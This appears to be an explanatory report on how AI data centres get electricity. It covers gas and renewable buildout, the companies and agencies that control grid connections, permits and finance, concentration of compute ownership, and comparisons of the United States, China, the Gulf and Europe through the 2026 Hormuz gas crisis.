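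A company can do both because it matches its electricity use over a whole year. A data centre that uses 7 TWh a year can match that with 3.2 GW of solar panels, which produce about four times what the site needs at midday and nothing at night. The midday surplus cuts emissions if it displaces power from gas or coal plants, but it cuts them by less as solar power spreads and fewer of those plants run at noon. As with the reactor contracts, the purchase cuts emissions only if the solar farm would not have been built without it.

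The IEA projected in 2025 that renewables would supply about half of the growth in data centre electricity use worldwide. For the United States, Scotten reports, the Union of Concerned Scientists found that fossil fuels, mostly gas, would meet most new AI demand under current policies. Clean power used by new data centres also cannot replace older fossil plants. In 2025, American wind and solar output grew by 87 TWh, far more than data centre demand did, but fossil generation still rose because other demand was growing too.

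Extra gas pushes out coal at first, because coal plants often have spare capacity and respond quickly to prices. Investors in wind and solar farms look at prices many years ahead. If they expect plentiful gas to keep electricity cheap, they build fewer farms, and over time the gas replaces renewables instead of coal. The economists Bård Harstad and Katinka Holtsmark named this the gas trap in 2025.

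The gas trap works through low expected prices, so it doesn't describe the present boom very well. AI demand has raised the price of capacity and of new gas plants, which should make wind and solar more attractive to investors. The trap could describe the 2040s much better. If data centres then need less power than utilities planned for, surplus gas plants could keep electricity prices low and discourage investment in wind and solar. An on-site plant with no grid link can't lower grid prices in this way.

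### When cheap clean power isn't enough

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models how AI and clean power affect each other. A policymaker first chooses how much renewable capacity to build for AI. A developer then chooses how capable to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Reaching capability x takes energy in proportion to x^(1+α), where α is zero or more, so a high α means each improvement takes much more energy than the last. When renewables run short, the developer can use grid power, some of it fossil.

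The result depends on whether the market value of capability grows faster than the energy it needs. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why.

| | Value to the developer | Energy cost | Best x when c = 50 | Best x when c = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value grows faster | 100x² | c × x^1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy grows faster | 100x | c × x² | 1 | 0.625 |

In the first row, a higher energy cost c reduces the developer's profit but does not change its choice. In the second row, it cuts capability to 0.625 and energy use, which is proportional to x², by about 60%.

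Gui and Dai call the first case market-led scaling. The developer pursues the most capable model even if fossil plants supply some of the power, so building renewables can support more AI without ending fossil use. Gui and Dai also assume that AI helps people adapt to climate change, for instance through better forecasts and disaster response. Worse climate damage therefore makes AI more valuable and strengthens the case for running it on fossil power. They call this the adaptation trap. In the second case, resource-led scaling, energy costs restrain the developer, and worse damage can justify building enough renewables to supply all of AI's power.

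Gui and Dai's case study with realistic numbers produces both outcomes, and they think the market-led case may hold near today's frontier. The buildout partly supports this, since many developers already accept on-site power that costs far more than grid power to open sooner, so they are unlikely to wait for solar power that is slightly cheaper than gas. Gui and Dai find that even AI that lowers the cost of renewables can worsen the trap, unless the savings are large enough to eliminate fossil power. Competition between AI developers helps only when the market is modest, because thin profit margins make them care about energy costs.

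The model has one period and a policymaker who maximises public welfare, so it leaves out the long life of gas plants and the politics of building renewables. Ignoring how long gas plants last probably makes it too optimistic. If AI matures and energy costs start to matter to developers, as in the resource-led case, their gas turbines will already be in place, so cheap renewables will probably displace less gas than the model predicts.

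## Which companies and agencies decide how fast compute can grow

An AI developer needs several other organisations to agree before it can switch on its servers, even if it will pay almost any price for electricity. Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, grows only as fast as developers can get all these agreements for the same site at about the same time.

### The decisions behind one data centre

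| Decision | Who makes it | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date for a turbine or engine | The manufacturer | An early order and a large deposit |
| Grid connection | The local utility, with the regional grid operator | Land, study fees and an early place in the queue |
| Electricity contract | The utility, often subject to a state commission | Collateral and minimum payments |
| Air permit for on-site generation | Usually a state agency, under federal standards | Cleaner equipment or a limit on running hours |
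| Land use | The city or county | Tax revenue and limits on noise and water use |
| Finance | Banks, insurers and private credit funds | A long lease from a tenant that can pay |

A data centre connected to the grid doesn't need its own turbines or an air permit for them, and an off-grid one doesn't need the utility. Both need land and financing.

A project can clear one of these hurdles and still fail at another. Since 2020, power projects totalling about 24 GW have failed in PJM after signing connection agreements. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) attributes these failures mainly to permit denials, supply delays and financing that fell through.

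The decisions also depend on one another. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, describe a circular problem for developers of on-site generation. Lenders want the developer to have a contract with a reliable customer, and the customer wants a believable opening date before signing. The developer can't offer that date until it has borrowed money to pay deposits on equipment.

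### Why early and rich buyers do well

A company with enough cash can break this circle by paying the deposits itself. Microsoft's operations generated $58 billion in cash in the three months to September 2026, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and its capital spending was $45.2 billion.

Such a company can also afford to reserve power it may never use. Suppose deposits and fees for 1 GW come to $100 million, and the reservation would let a campus open a year earlier. By Pandey and colleagues' estimate, that year is worth $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. Even if only a tenth of the revenue is profit, the reservation breaks even on average with about a one in ten chance of being used. A hyperscaler, one of the few companies with the largest fleets of data centres, can take this bet at a dozen sites, while a start-up with $200 million in the bank could hardly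 take it once.

Early turbine buyers have also benefited from rising prices. A buyer who fixed a price with GE Vernova last year probably pays about a third less than one ordering now.

AI companies often have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they'll have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that buying too much eats into profits, while buying too little drives customers away. In April 2026, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand.

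### How an AI company rents its way in

Anthropic is the best-documented case of an AI company that had to rely on other companies' credit to build data centres. When it announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme.

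About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
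| A2, repaid first | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The gap between A2 and B is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee could be saving at most that much on the A2 debt, because part of the gap is the extra that lenders charge for being repaid last.

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres for Anthropic's chips. They lease the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's, protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google also received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

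A hyperscaler would not need these guarantees. Anthropic still got its capacity quickly, but it now depends on a competitor's credit for the buildings and on the same competitor's chips to fill them. A younger company without fast-growing revenue or a supplier willing to back it would find this route much harder.

The advantage of a site that already has power is hard to copy. Such a site comes with a large grid connection, finished grid studies, permits, equipment and a construction crew, and a rival starting on undeveloped land has to assemble each of them. This is why Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers that already had powered sites. They paid for access to sites those developers had secured early, and had to share the proceeds.

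### Who holds the capacity

Companies disclose few details of their power contracts, so ownership of AI chips is the best available proxy for who controls the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The companies that train the leading models are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

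| Developer | Million H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Rented, mostly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | Its own data centres |

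The ranges overlap, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers together probably have under half. Ownership of chips is therefore more concentrated than their use by labs, and the owners decide who else can use them. Two large customers asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity on one type of its own processor, and Amazon refused because other customers needed some.

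On-site generation is following a similar pattern. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of it between January and early September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Texas, as well as 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of large turbines in Wyoming. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta also hold the contracts for nearly 8 GW of existing, restarted and upgraded nuclear capacity.

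AI capacity is also concentrated in a few places. Xie and colleagues find that the United States had 67% of the world's identified AI data centre capacity in 2024, and they expect 73% in 2030. Texas would rise from 14% of the world total to 25%, and Texas, Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Virginia together would have 46%. Louisiana alone would have about 8%, so the five elected members of its utility commission, who mostly set household electricity rates, have a lot of influence over AI.

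The largest sites on that list are less certain than the national totals. Xie and colleagues' four biggest campuses for 2030 belong to the developer Fermi America, Crusoe, Meta and an undisclosed operator. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. Its five largest, totalling 9.1 GW, are Microsoft's in Wisconsin, Amazon's for Anthropic in Indiana, OpenAI's in New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Announced sites seem much more likely to be built if they have a well-known tenant or owner.

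### Developers, oil companies and utilities

Some of the new intermediaries got into AI because they already had electricity. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, three of the developers behind Anthropic's sites, began as bitcoin miners, whose machines also need large, cheap power connections. They now earn rent by housing AI chips. A small company's power connection may be the most valuable thing it owns, since a tenant might otherwise wait years for its own.

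Other intermediaries, such as VoltaGrid, sell the power itself, supplying electricity from gas engines under long contracts that guarantee the amount and reliability. VoltaGrid can truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready. The pipeline company Williams and the turbine owner Solaris offer similar services. The tenant avoids buying a power plant, and the seller may be able to move the engines to another customer later.

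Oil and gas companies have another reason to sell electricity. West Texas often produces more gas than its pipelines can carry, which keeps the local price low, and a power plant next to a data centre gives producers another way to sell it. Chevron will supply Microsoft with 2.7 GW, more than half of the on-site capacity Microsoft has signed this year. The deal gives Chevron a direct stake in AI's use of gas, and it resembles the commercial alliances that Unruh describes as sustaining carbon lock-in.

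Utilities choose among many applicants and face less pressure to deliver on time than suppliers of on-site power do. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a utility offering a customer 500 MW in 2027, then moving the date to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers aren't available. Often the utility pays no penalty, even when the customer has put up large sums as security. Contracts for on-site power tend to penalise delay, according to Holbrook and colleagues, which makes them more attractive to a company racing its competitors. SemiAnalysis, which published both studies, sells data to companies in this market and tends to be optimistic about on-site power.

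### States and federal agencies

The state makes most of the important decisions about an on-site gas plant. The plant's air permit depends on its potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release running at full power all year. Above 250 US tons a year, a simple-cycle plant generally faces a full federal-style review, with air-quality modelling, public comment and a requirement for the best available pollution controls. A developer can stay below that threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on fuel or running hours, but lifting the limit later requires the full review, as though the plant were new. This is one of the few ways a regulator can hold a bridge plant to its temporary role.

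Developers can also choose between states' permitting rules, as xAI did near Memphis. Mississippi let xAI's turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit, and in March 2026 approved 41 permanent ones with 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court, and the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January that a federal emission standard covers turbines of this size. Slower permitting elsewhere has pushed developers to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less, at Oracle's campus in New Mexico and a Nebius site in New Jersey.

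Anthropic complained in 2025 that lengthy and patchwork regulation was delaying American data centres by years. The complaint has some merit, but the patchwork also lets developers choose among states, and a single strict national rule would probably suit them less.

States can attach conditions as well. In May 2026 Texas regulators let a 760 MW data centre draw on an existing 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. In an emergency, the data centre has to cut its use or switch to backup within 30 minutes so that the plant can send its full output to the grid.

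Federal agencies have fewer direct vetoes. Apart from FERC's transmission rules, they exert influence mostly by helping projects, as with the federal land for the Pike County campus. GE Vernova was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about making more turbines, according to Bloomberg Law's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). If turbines remain scarce, a government that helps a manufacturer expand might want a say in which buyers get turbines first.

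### Communities that block projects

Local opposition has become a constraint on building data centres. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reported in August that numerous jurisdictions around the world had moratoriums on their construction. The IEA finds that people worry about electricity prices, the local environment and AI's effect on jobs. A better-designed data centre could ease the first two worries but not the third.

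Hyperscale data centres use at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four American states, according to *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026), which reports on a Harvard-led study.

A city or county can usually block only what happens within its borders. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and continued under the county's jurisdiction. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract in December.

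Moratoriums may also help companies that already have permits. They typically freeze new applications while officials write rules, which makes permitted sites more valuable. The legal standing of moratoriums is uncertain because, according to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!, some lawsuits claim they are unconstitutional.

It's hard to say how much local opposition has reduced compute growth. Latitude Media reports that Global Energy Monitor doubts how much of the planned gas capacity will be built, partly because of local moratoriums and public opposition. But a developer that loses one site will often build at another, so adding up blocked projects would overstate the effect. Opposition probably slows growth mainly by delaying projects, especially for companies with only one site to fall back on.

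### Is power really the limit?

The claim that power limits AI had strong support in late 2025. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company had for several years been short of space or power for its chips, rather than chips themselves. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, agreed that power might be the bottleneck but expected chips to become the bottleneck at some point, according to The Stack.

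There is still a good case that power limits how fast compute can grow. Ontiveros and colleagues expect American developers to add 21 GW of data centre capacity in 2026, while the country adds barely 15 GW a year of power capacity that grid operators can count on in a shortage. Factories and households need some of that too. PJM's auction for 2027–28 left the region about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the data centres. That fits the finding by Norris and colleagues that flexible data centres could use a lot of spare capacity, but it would mean that the shortage is of grid connections rather than fuel or generators.

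Since then, chips and memory have become a much stronger rival explanation for what limits compute growth. AI chips need fast memory, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) also lists advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory, as a bottleneck. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion on capital projects in a year, including about $25 billion due to higher prices for memory and other components. Holbrook and colleagues put on-site power at $5 billion per gigawatt, so that $25 billion would pay for the power plants at five gigawatt-scale campuses.

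Large companies can pay to get round power delays because a power plant costs little compared with the data centre it supplies. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A $5 billion power plant brings the total to $49 billion, and paying twice as much for the plant adds only about 10%.

Holbrook and colleagues go further and say that an AI company can recover the cost of a plant in 20 days, since it can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt by answering customers' requests. That looks like a best case. Anthropic had about $47 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026 and was probably using 1.3 GW or more, including power for training, which gives at most about $36 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, paying off the plant would take about seven weeks of revenue, which is still quick.

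Little of the on-site power ordered for AI data centres is running yet. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone, but Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of the year. Most of 2026's new data centres will therefore still run on the grid. SemiAnalysis projects 40 GW of on-site power by 2028, while the IEA projects 15 to 27 GW for 2030. A guest on a podcast covered in Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* expects batteries to play a larger role.

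Capital is the third possible bottleneck. The Information calls it the primary one, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Its panel consisted of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily and so would feel a shortage of capital first. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

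One successful borrower is fairly weak evidence for a whole industry, though. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same model for more than 20 GW through 2028. Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal, which covers just over 1 GW, is $29 billion. If it guaranteed the rest on the same terms, its total exposure would exceed $500 billion, although the amount at risk falls as tenants pay. Broadcom would probably need other guarantors well before reaching that total.

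The growth of the largest sites suggests that power constraints have not stopped the leading companies from expanding so far. The size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power delays have raised costs and moved campuses to Texas, but these figures show no clear slowdown.

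On the 2026 evidence, chips and memory look like the tighter limit for hyperscalers and the largest AI labs, and probably will be until the end of 2027. A company without a powered site is more likely to be short of power, while a developer without a strong tenant is limited by finance. Power could become the main limit for everyone around 2028, when more memory should be available and, if Ontiveros and colleagues are right, the grid will have no spare capacity left. New gas plants for the grid will only start arriving in larger numbers that year, so much depends on whether the 75 GW of on-site orders become working plants.

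Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, that many chips would need about 2.2 GW of power. Newer chips need less, but this figure covers only one supplier's shipments in one quarter.

### How long an early position lasts

Turbine delivery slots that companies reserved early already seem to be losing value. SemiAnalysis counts 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centre power, up from 12 a year ago, and many of them make engines rather than turbines. More turbines are reaching the second-hand market as projects fail and their owners resell equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues thought in June that turbine orders might be near a temporary peak, and GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are both expanding. A company with a 2030 delivery slot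 may find that the shortage it paid to avoid has ended.

Grid connections should hold their value longer, because no factory can make more of them. Better chips add to that value. AI hardware improves by about 40% a year in computing per unit of electricity. At that rate, replacing all the servers on a 1 GW connection after five years would give its owner more than five times the computing.

Efficiency gains alone won't let newcomers catch up, because the leaders get the same 40% gain. A newcomer with 100 MW may be able to train a decent model on a site that would once have been too small, but a company with ten times the power still has ten times the compute. The gap closes only if the leaders stop seeking more, and so far they haven't. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while its electricity capacity tripled, so it used the efficiency gains to grow and still sought more power.

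Software can also get more work out of existing servers. Microsoft raised the work its Copilot servers handle by more than 50% in one quarter, and similar gains across its AI chips freed capacity that it sold to customers. Such gains help companies with many servers more than those with few.

Renting out compute limits how far companies that have reserved power can shut out their rivals. SpaceX, which owns some of the largest AI data centres, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its direct competitors. Utilities charge for most of the reserved power whether or not anyone uses it, so owners have good reason to rent out capacity their own models don't need. The owner sets the price, though, and rivals keep the compute only for as long as the owner can spare it.

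## Power supply and the competition between countries

In the United States, a company that wants a gigawatt of power needs a utility, a state commission, a turbine maker and several lenders to agree. In China, the state owns the grid and most of the large power plants. In the Gulf monarchies, the government usually controls the utility, the gas fields and the main local investor in AI. These differences affect how quickly each country can power new data centres, and what it will be left with if AI needs less electricity than planned.

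### New plants in the United States and China

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, and the energy data company Enerdata reports that developers there plan a record 86 GW for 2026.

| GW | China, added in 2025 | United States, planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 43.4 |
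| Wind | 119 | 11.8 |
| Coal and gas | about 93 | 6.3 (all gas) |
| Batteries | counted separately | 24.3 |
| Total | 543 | 86 |

China has to build more than the United States because it uses more than twice as much electricity and its demand is growing faster. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that demand will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States, or roughly 570 TWh and 85 TWh. At typical capacity factors, China's new wind and solar farms will produce about enough to cover its demand growth. The new American plants would produce about 165 TWh a year, nearly twice the growth in US demand, so neither country is short of new electricity over a whole year.

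The United States is short of firm power. Only 6.3 GW of its planned additions are gas plants, according to the EIA, and some of that only replaces old gas plants due to retire. China's new coal and gas plants alone total about six times the dependable capacity that Ontiveros and colleagues calculate the United States adds in a year.

China also has a lot of spare capacity in its existing plants. Its coal and gas fleet totals just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and runs at less than half of that on average. Raising the fleet's average utilisation by one percentage point would generate another 131 TWh a year, nearly twice the growth in global data centre electricity use in 2025. American grids have spare capacity too, but mostly outside peak hours.

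### American gas and Chinese coal

The IEA expects the United States to invest more in fossil-fuel power than China in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*). American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, while Chinese investment in coal and gas power is falling because of domestic policy changes and high gas prices.

This comparison is in dollars, and a dollar buys much less capacity in the United States than in China. New American gas plants recently cost $2,400 or more per kilowatt, while a Chinese coal plant usually costs well under $1,000. Much of the American money is also going into plants that will open towards 2030, so the plants opening this year reflect little of the commitment to gas. Since the start of 2025, on-site plants for American data centres have accounted for more approved investment in gas generation than any country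 except the United States.

Federal policy works in the same direction. The Trump administration is phasing out tax credits for renewables, and the IEA has cut its forecast for American wind and solar. Developers rushing to qualify before the credits end probably account for part of the 2026 solar record.

China is committing itself to coal plants that may run less and less. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of its generating capacity in 2025 but only 22% of its output, according to China's State Council, so they produced less than half as much per gigawatt as the average for all plants. Coal still meets demand on most nights and calm days. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air expects the new coal and gas plants to sharply reduce how much such plants run on average, and warns that the new ones could become an obstacle to clean energy.

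Since 2024 China has paid coal plants for being available, which makes it more affordable to keep them as backup. But provincial governments and state-owned companies have jobs and debts tied to these plants, and they influence how much wind and solar power the grid accepts. China's lock-in to coal therefore depends more on whether officials let the plants sit idle than on running costs.

AI has little to do with China's power construction. Even ten times the electricity that Xie and colleagues expect Chinese AI data centres to use in 2030 would be less than 2% of what China uses now. In the United States, data centres account for half of the expected growth in electricity demand to 2030. If AI demand falls short, American utilities will have built capacity for demand that didn't appear, while the effect on China would be small.

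### The Gulf and Europe

In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 and its American partners, including OpenAI, announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, inside a planned 5 GW campus that would draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. A state that owns the utility can promise that much electricity without a public fight over who pays. But it doesn't fully control such a project, because the chips are American and have needed an export licence from Washington.

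Solar panels and batteries are a realistic alternative to gas in Gulf countries. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi's state-owned energy companies announced a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries that would supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, for about $6 billion. Construction would cost about $63 per MWh over 25 years at the 7.7% financing cost used for the American examples, around a third of the IEA's estimate for on-site gas power in the United States. Few places have such reliable sunshine, though. Gulf countries generate most of their electricity from gas, and new data centres would increase gas use wherever solar and batteries don't keep up with demand.

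Europe has plenty of new solar power, about 65 GW in the European Union in 2025, but too few grid connections, and waits for a connection in the United Kingdom are long. In Ireland, data centres already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity. The Irish energy regulator decided in late 2025 that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match the capacity they request. This protects the grid, but developers can comply most easily by installing gas engines, and Ireland imports most of its gas.

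Governments do more of the planning for AI in Europe than in the United States. The European Commission wants to support AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these would probably draw 150 to 200 MW, so half a dozen would need about as much power as a single large American campus. Their owners will compete with everyone else for grid connections. The long-lived infrastructure Europe is building (grid reinforcements, wind and solar farms) is useful whether or not AI takes off there, so Europe is more likely to end up with little compute than with unwanted power plants.

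### Can cheap power make up for scarce chips?

American export rules keep the best AI chips out of China, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. It is often claimed that China can compensate by running more of its weaker chips, because it has electricity to spare. Whether this works depends on which input runs out first:

computing capacity = the smaller of (chips available × computing per chip) and (power available ÷ power per chip × computing per chip)

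More electricity raises only the second quantity. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared the leading systems from Nvidia and Huawei, China's main AI chip company.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Computing, in petaflops (million billion calculations a second) | 180 | 300 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |

For the same amount of computing, Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity and 3.2 times as many chips.

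China can afford the extra electricity that less efficient chips use. To match 1 GW of Nvidia systems, it would need another 1.3 GW, which costs about $480 million a year at $60 per MWh and a 70% load. The Nvidia hardware costs about $30 billion. Inefficient chips are therefore not a great handicap to a country with spare power.

China's AI buildout is limited by its supply of chips. Matching 10 GW of Nvidia systems with Huawei's would take about 16 million Huawei chips and 23 GW of power, a quarter of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2025. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, about an eightieth of the number needed. Some outside estimates were several times higher, and both companies have since released newer systems, but even four times as many chips would be only a twentieth of that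 number. A million of these Huawei chips would need only 1.5 GW. Until Chinese factories make many millions a year, China will have far more power than its AI chips can use.

China's power advantage could matter if its chip production grows many times over, perhaps in the early 2030s, or if the American buildout hits a power limit around 2028. Under such a limit, American compute would grow only as fast as new power connections and better chips allowed, while China could switch on every chip it made. China can also quickly build sites for imported chips whenever Washington allows the sales. For now, the advantage is worth little unless China's supply of chips improves.

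### Turbines for other countries

Orders for new gas plants worldwide reached 130 GW in 2025, the most in 25 years, and the IEA says demand from the United States and, to a lesser extent, the Middle East is limiting how many turbines other countries can get soon. The shortage had begun by 2024, when buyers ordered about 80 GW of turbines and the three largest makers could produce around 30 GW, according to Argus Media. Poorer countries are bidding against very rich buyers. Gabbatiss reports that investment in grids and power supply for data centres reached $105 billion in 2025, more than all energy investment in Africa.

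Vietnam planned a rapid expansion of gas power by 2030, much of it burning imported liquefied natural gas (LNG). The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank that favours renewables over gas, expects Vietnam to miss its 2030 targets by 25.2 GW. The Philippines has another 10.7 GW of LNG plants in early development that probably have no turbines on order. IEEFA's *Global gas turbine shortages set to increase delays and costs* (2025) reports that turbine makers are telling developers to plan at least seven years ahead.

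Construction costs have risen from $700–1,000 per kilowatt to about $2,400, according to World Pipelines. One developer reportedly paid GE Vernova $25 million to reserve a slot for 2030. Under the American example plant's financing terms, the increase in construction costs adds $23 to $28 per MWh, and Vietnamese developers probably pay more to borrow.

The delays in Vietnam can't be blamed on American data centres alone. IEEFA describes the turbine shortage as adding to a long list of regulatory and financing problems, and two Vietnamese projects that have turbine contracts are still struggling to get financing. Buyers outside the United States also placed most of the turbine orders in 2025. The higher price is easier to attribute to the boom, since it applies to every buyer who hasn't yet signed a contract.

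A delayed gas plant isn't always bad for the climate or the country. Argus Media cites IEEFA's estimate that a wind or solar project takes about a year, while an LNG plant takes up to four even without a wait for turbines. Vietnam may fill the gap with solar farms, but it could also run its coal plants harder. Either way, the delay helped Vietnam in 2026. BowerGroupAsia's *Indo-Pacific Power Sector Shows Resilience Amid Energy Crunch* found that electricity tariffs in Vietnam, which relies on its own coal and hydropower, hadn't changed after the war with Iran began. In Singapore, which gets 93% of its power from gas, commercial rates rose by about a quarter between February and May.

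### The Hormuz crisis

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026 and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Almost 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) used to pass through it. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) forecasts that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates will export 54 billion cubic metres less LNG in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of about 45%.

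Prices rose steeply in countries that import LNG and hardly at all in the United States. The 2025 prices below come from the magazine Down To Earth, and the last column gives the cost of gas for an efficient combined-cycle plant.

| | 2025 average per MMBtu | 2026 price per MMBtu | Fuel per MWh in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.60 | $3.37 (forecast for the year) | $23 |
| Europe | $12.20 | about $16 (second quarter) | $109 |
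| Northeast Asia | $11.90 | $17.50 (second quarter) | $119 |

The IEA's midyear forecast assumed that the strait would fully reopen by September and that, if it did, new export plants elsewhere would roughly make up for the loss. But European prices climbed to $28.51 in October. By November, the agency was forecasting a 3% fall in world LNG supply if the disruption continued, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026).

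Countries responded with the resources they had at home. Several in Asia and Europe switched from gas to coal, and the IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* attributes this year's rise in coal demand to the war. China's gas use fell by about 4% between March and June. The Star's *Iran War pushes Asia to think twice before doubling down on LNG* (2026) reports that China's state oil company Sinopec has cancelled an LNG terminal expansion in Tianjin and is developing a gas field in the southwest instead. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on LNG and can't outbid richer countries, had to ration electricity. In Australia, wholesale power was about 45% cheaper in the second quarter than a year earlier, thanks to renewables and a fast-growing battery fleet.

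The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, calls the current crisis the largest energy shock in history. Evans (2026), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that many governments now treat electrification and domestic energy as a matter of security. Yet the Outlook's main scenarios have barely changed since last year, because they count laws and firmly developed policies, and governments have had only a few months to write any. The IEA therefore added an "additional response" case, in which reactions to the crisis make oil and gas decline faster.

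Domestic energy can also mean coal. Boshell (2026), in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, notes that security worries are extending coal's life in some countries. Solar has the cost advantage, at least for new plants. Gas Outlook (2026) cites an IEEFA estimate that LNG prices 50% above their 2025 average would raise the cost of gas power by nearly 40% and of solar power by only about 3%. But a government that already owns a coal plant can use it immediately, the same advantage that keeps old gas plants open in the United States.

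### What the crisis means for data centres that run on gas

High gas prices overseas have had almost no effect on American data centres. Average wholesale electricity prices in the United States were about the same in the second quarter as a year earlier, because LNG terminals can export only a limited amount of American gas, however high the price abroad. That protection will weaken as export capacity grows. The government has let two terminals export more, and since March companies have decided to build three more LNG projects, due to start up around 2030.

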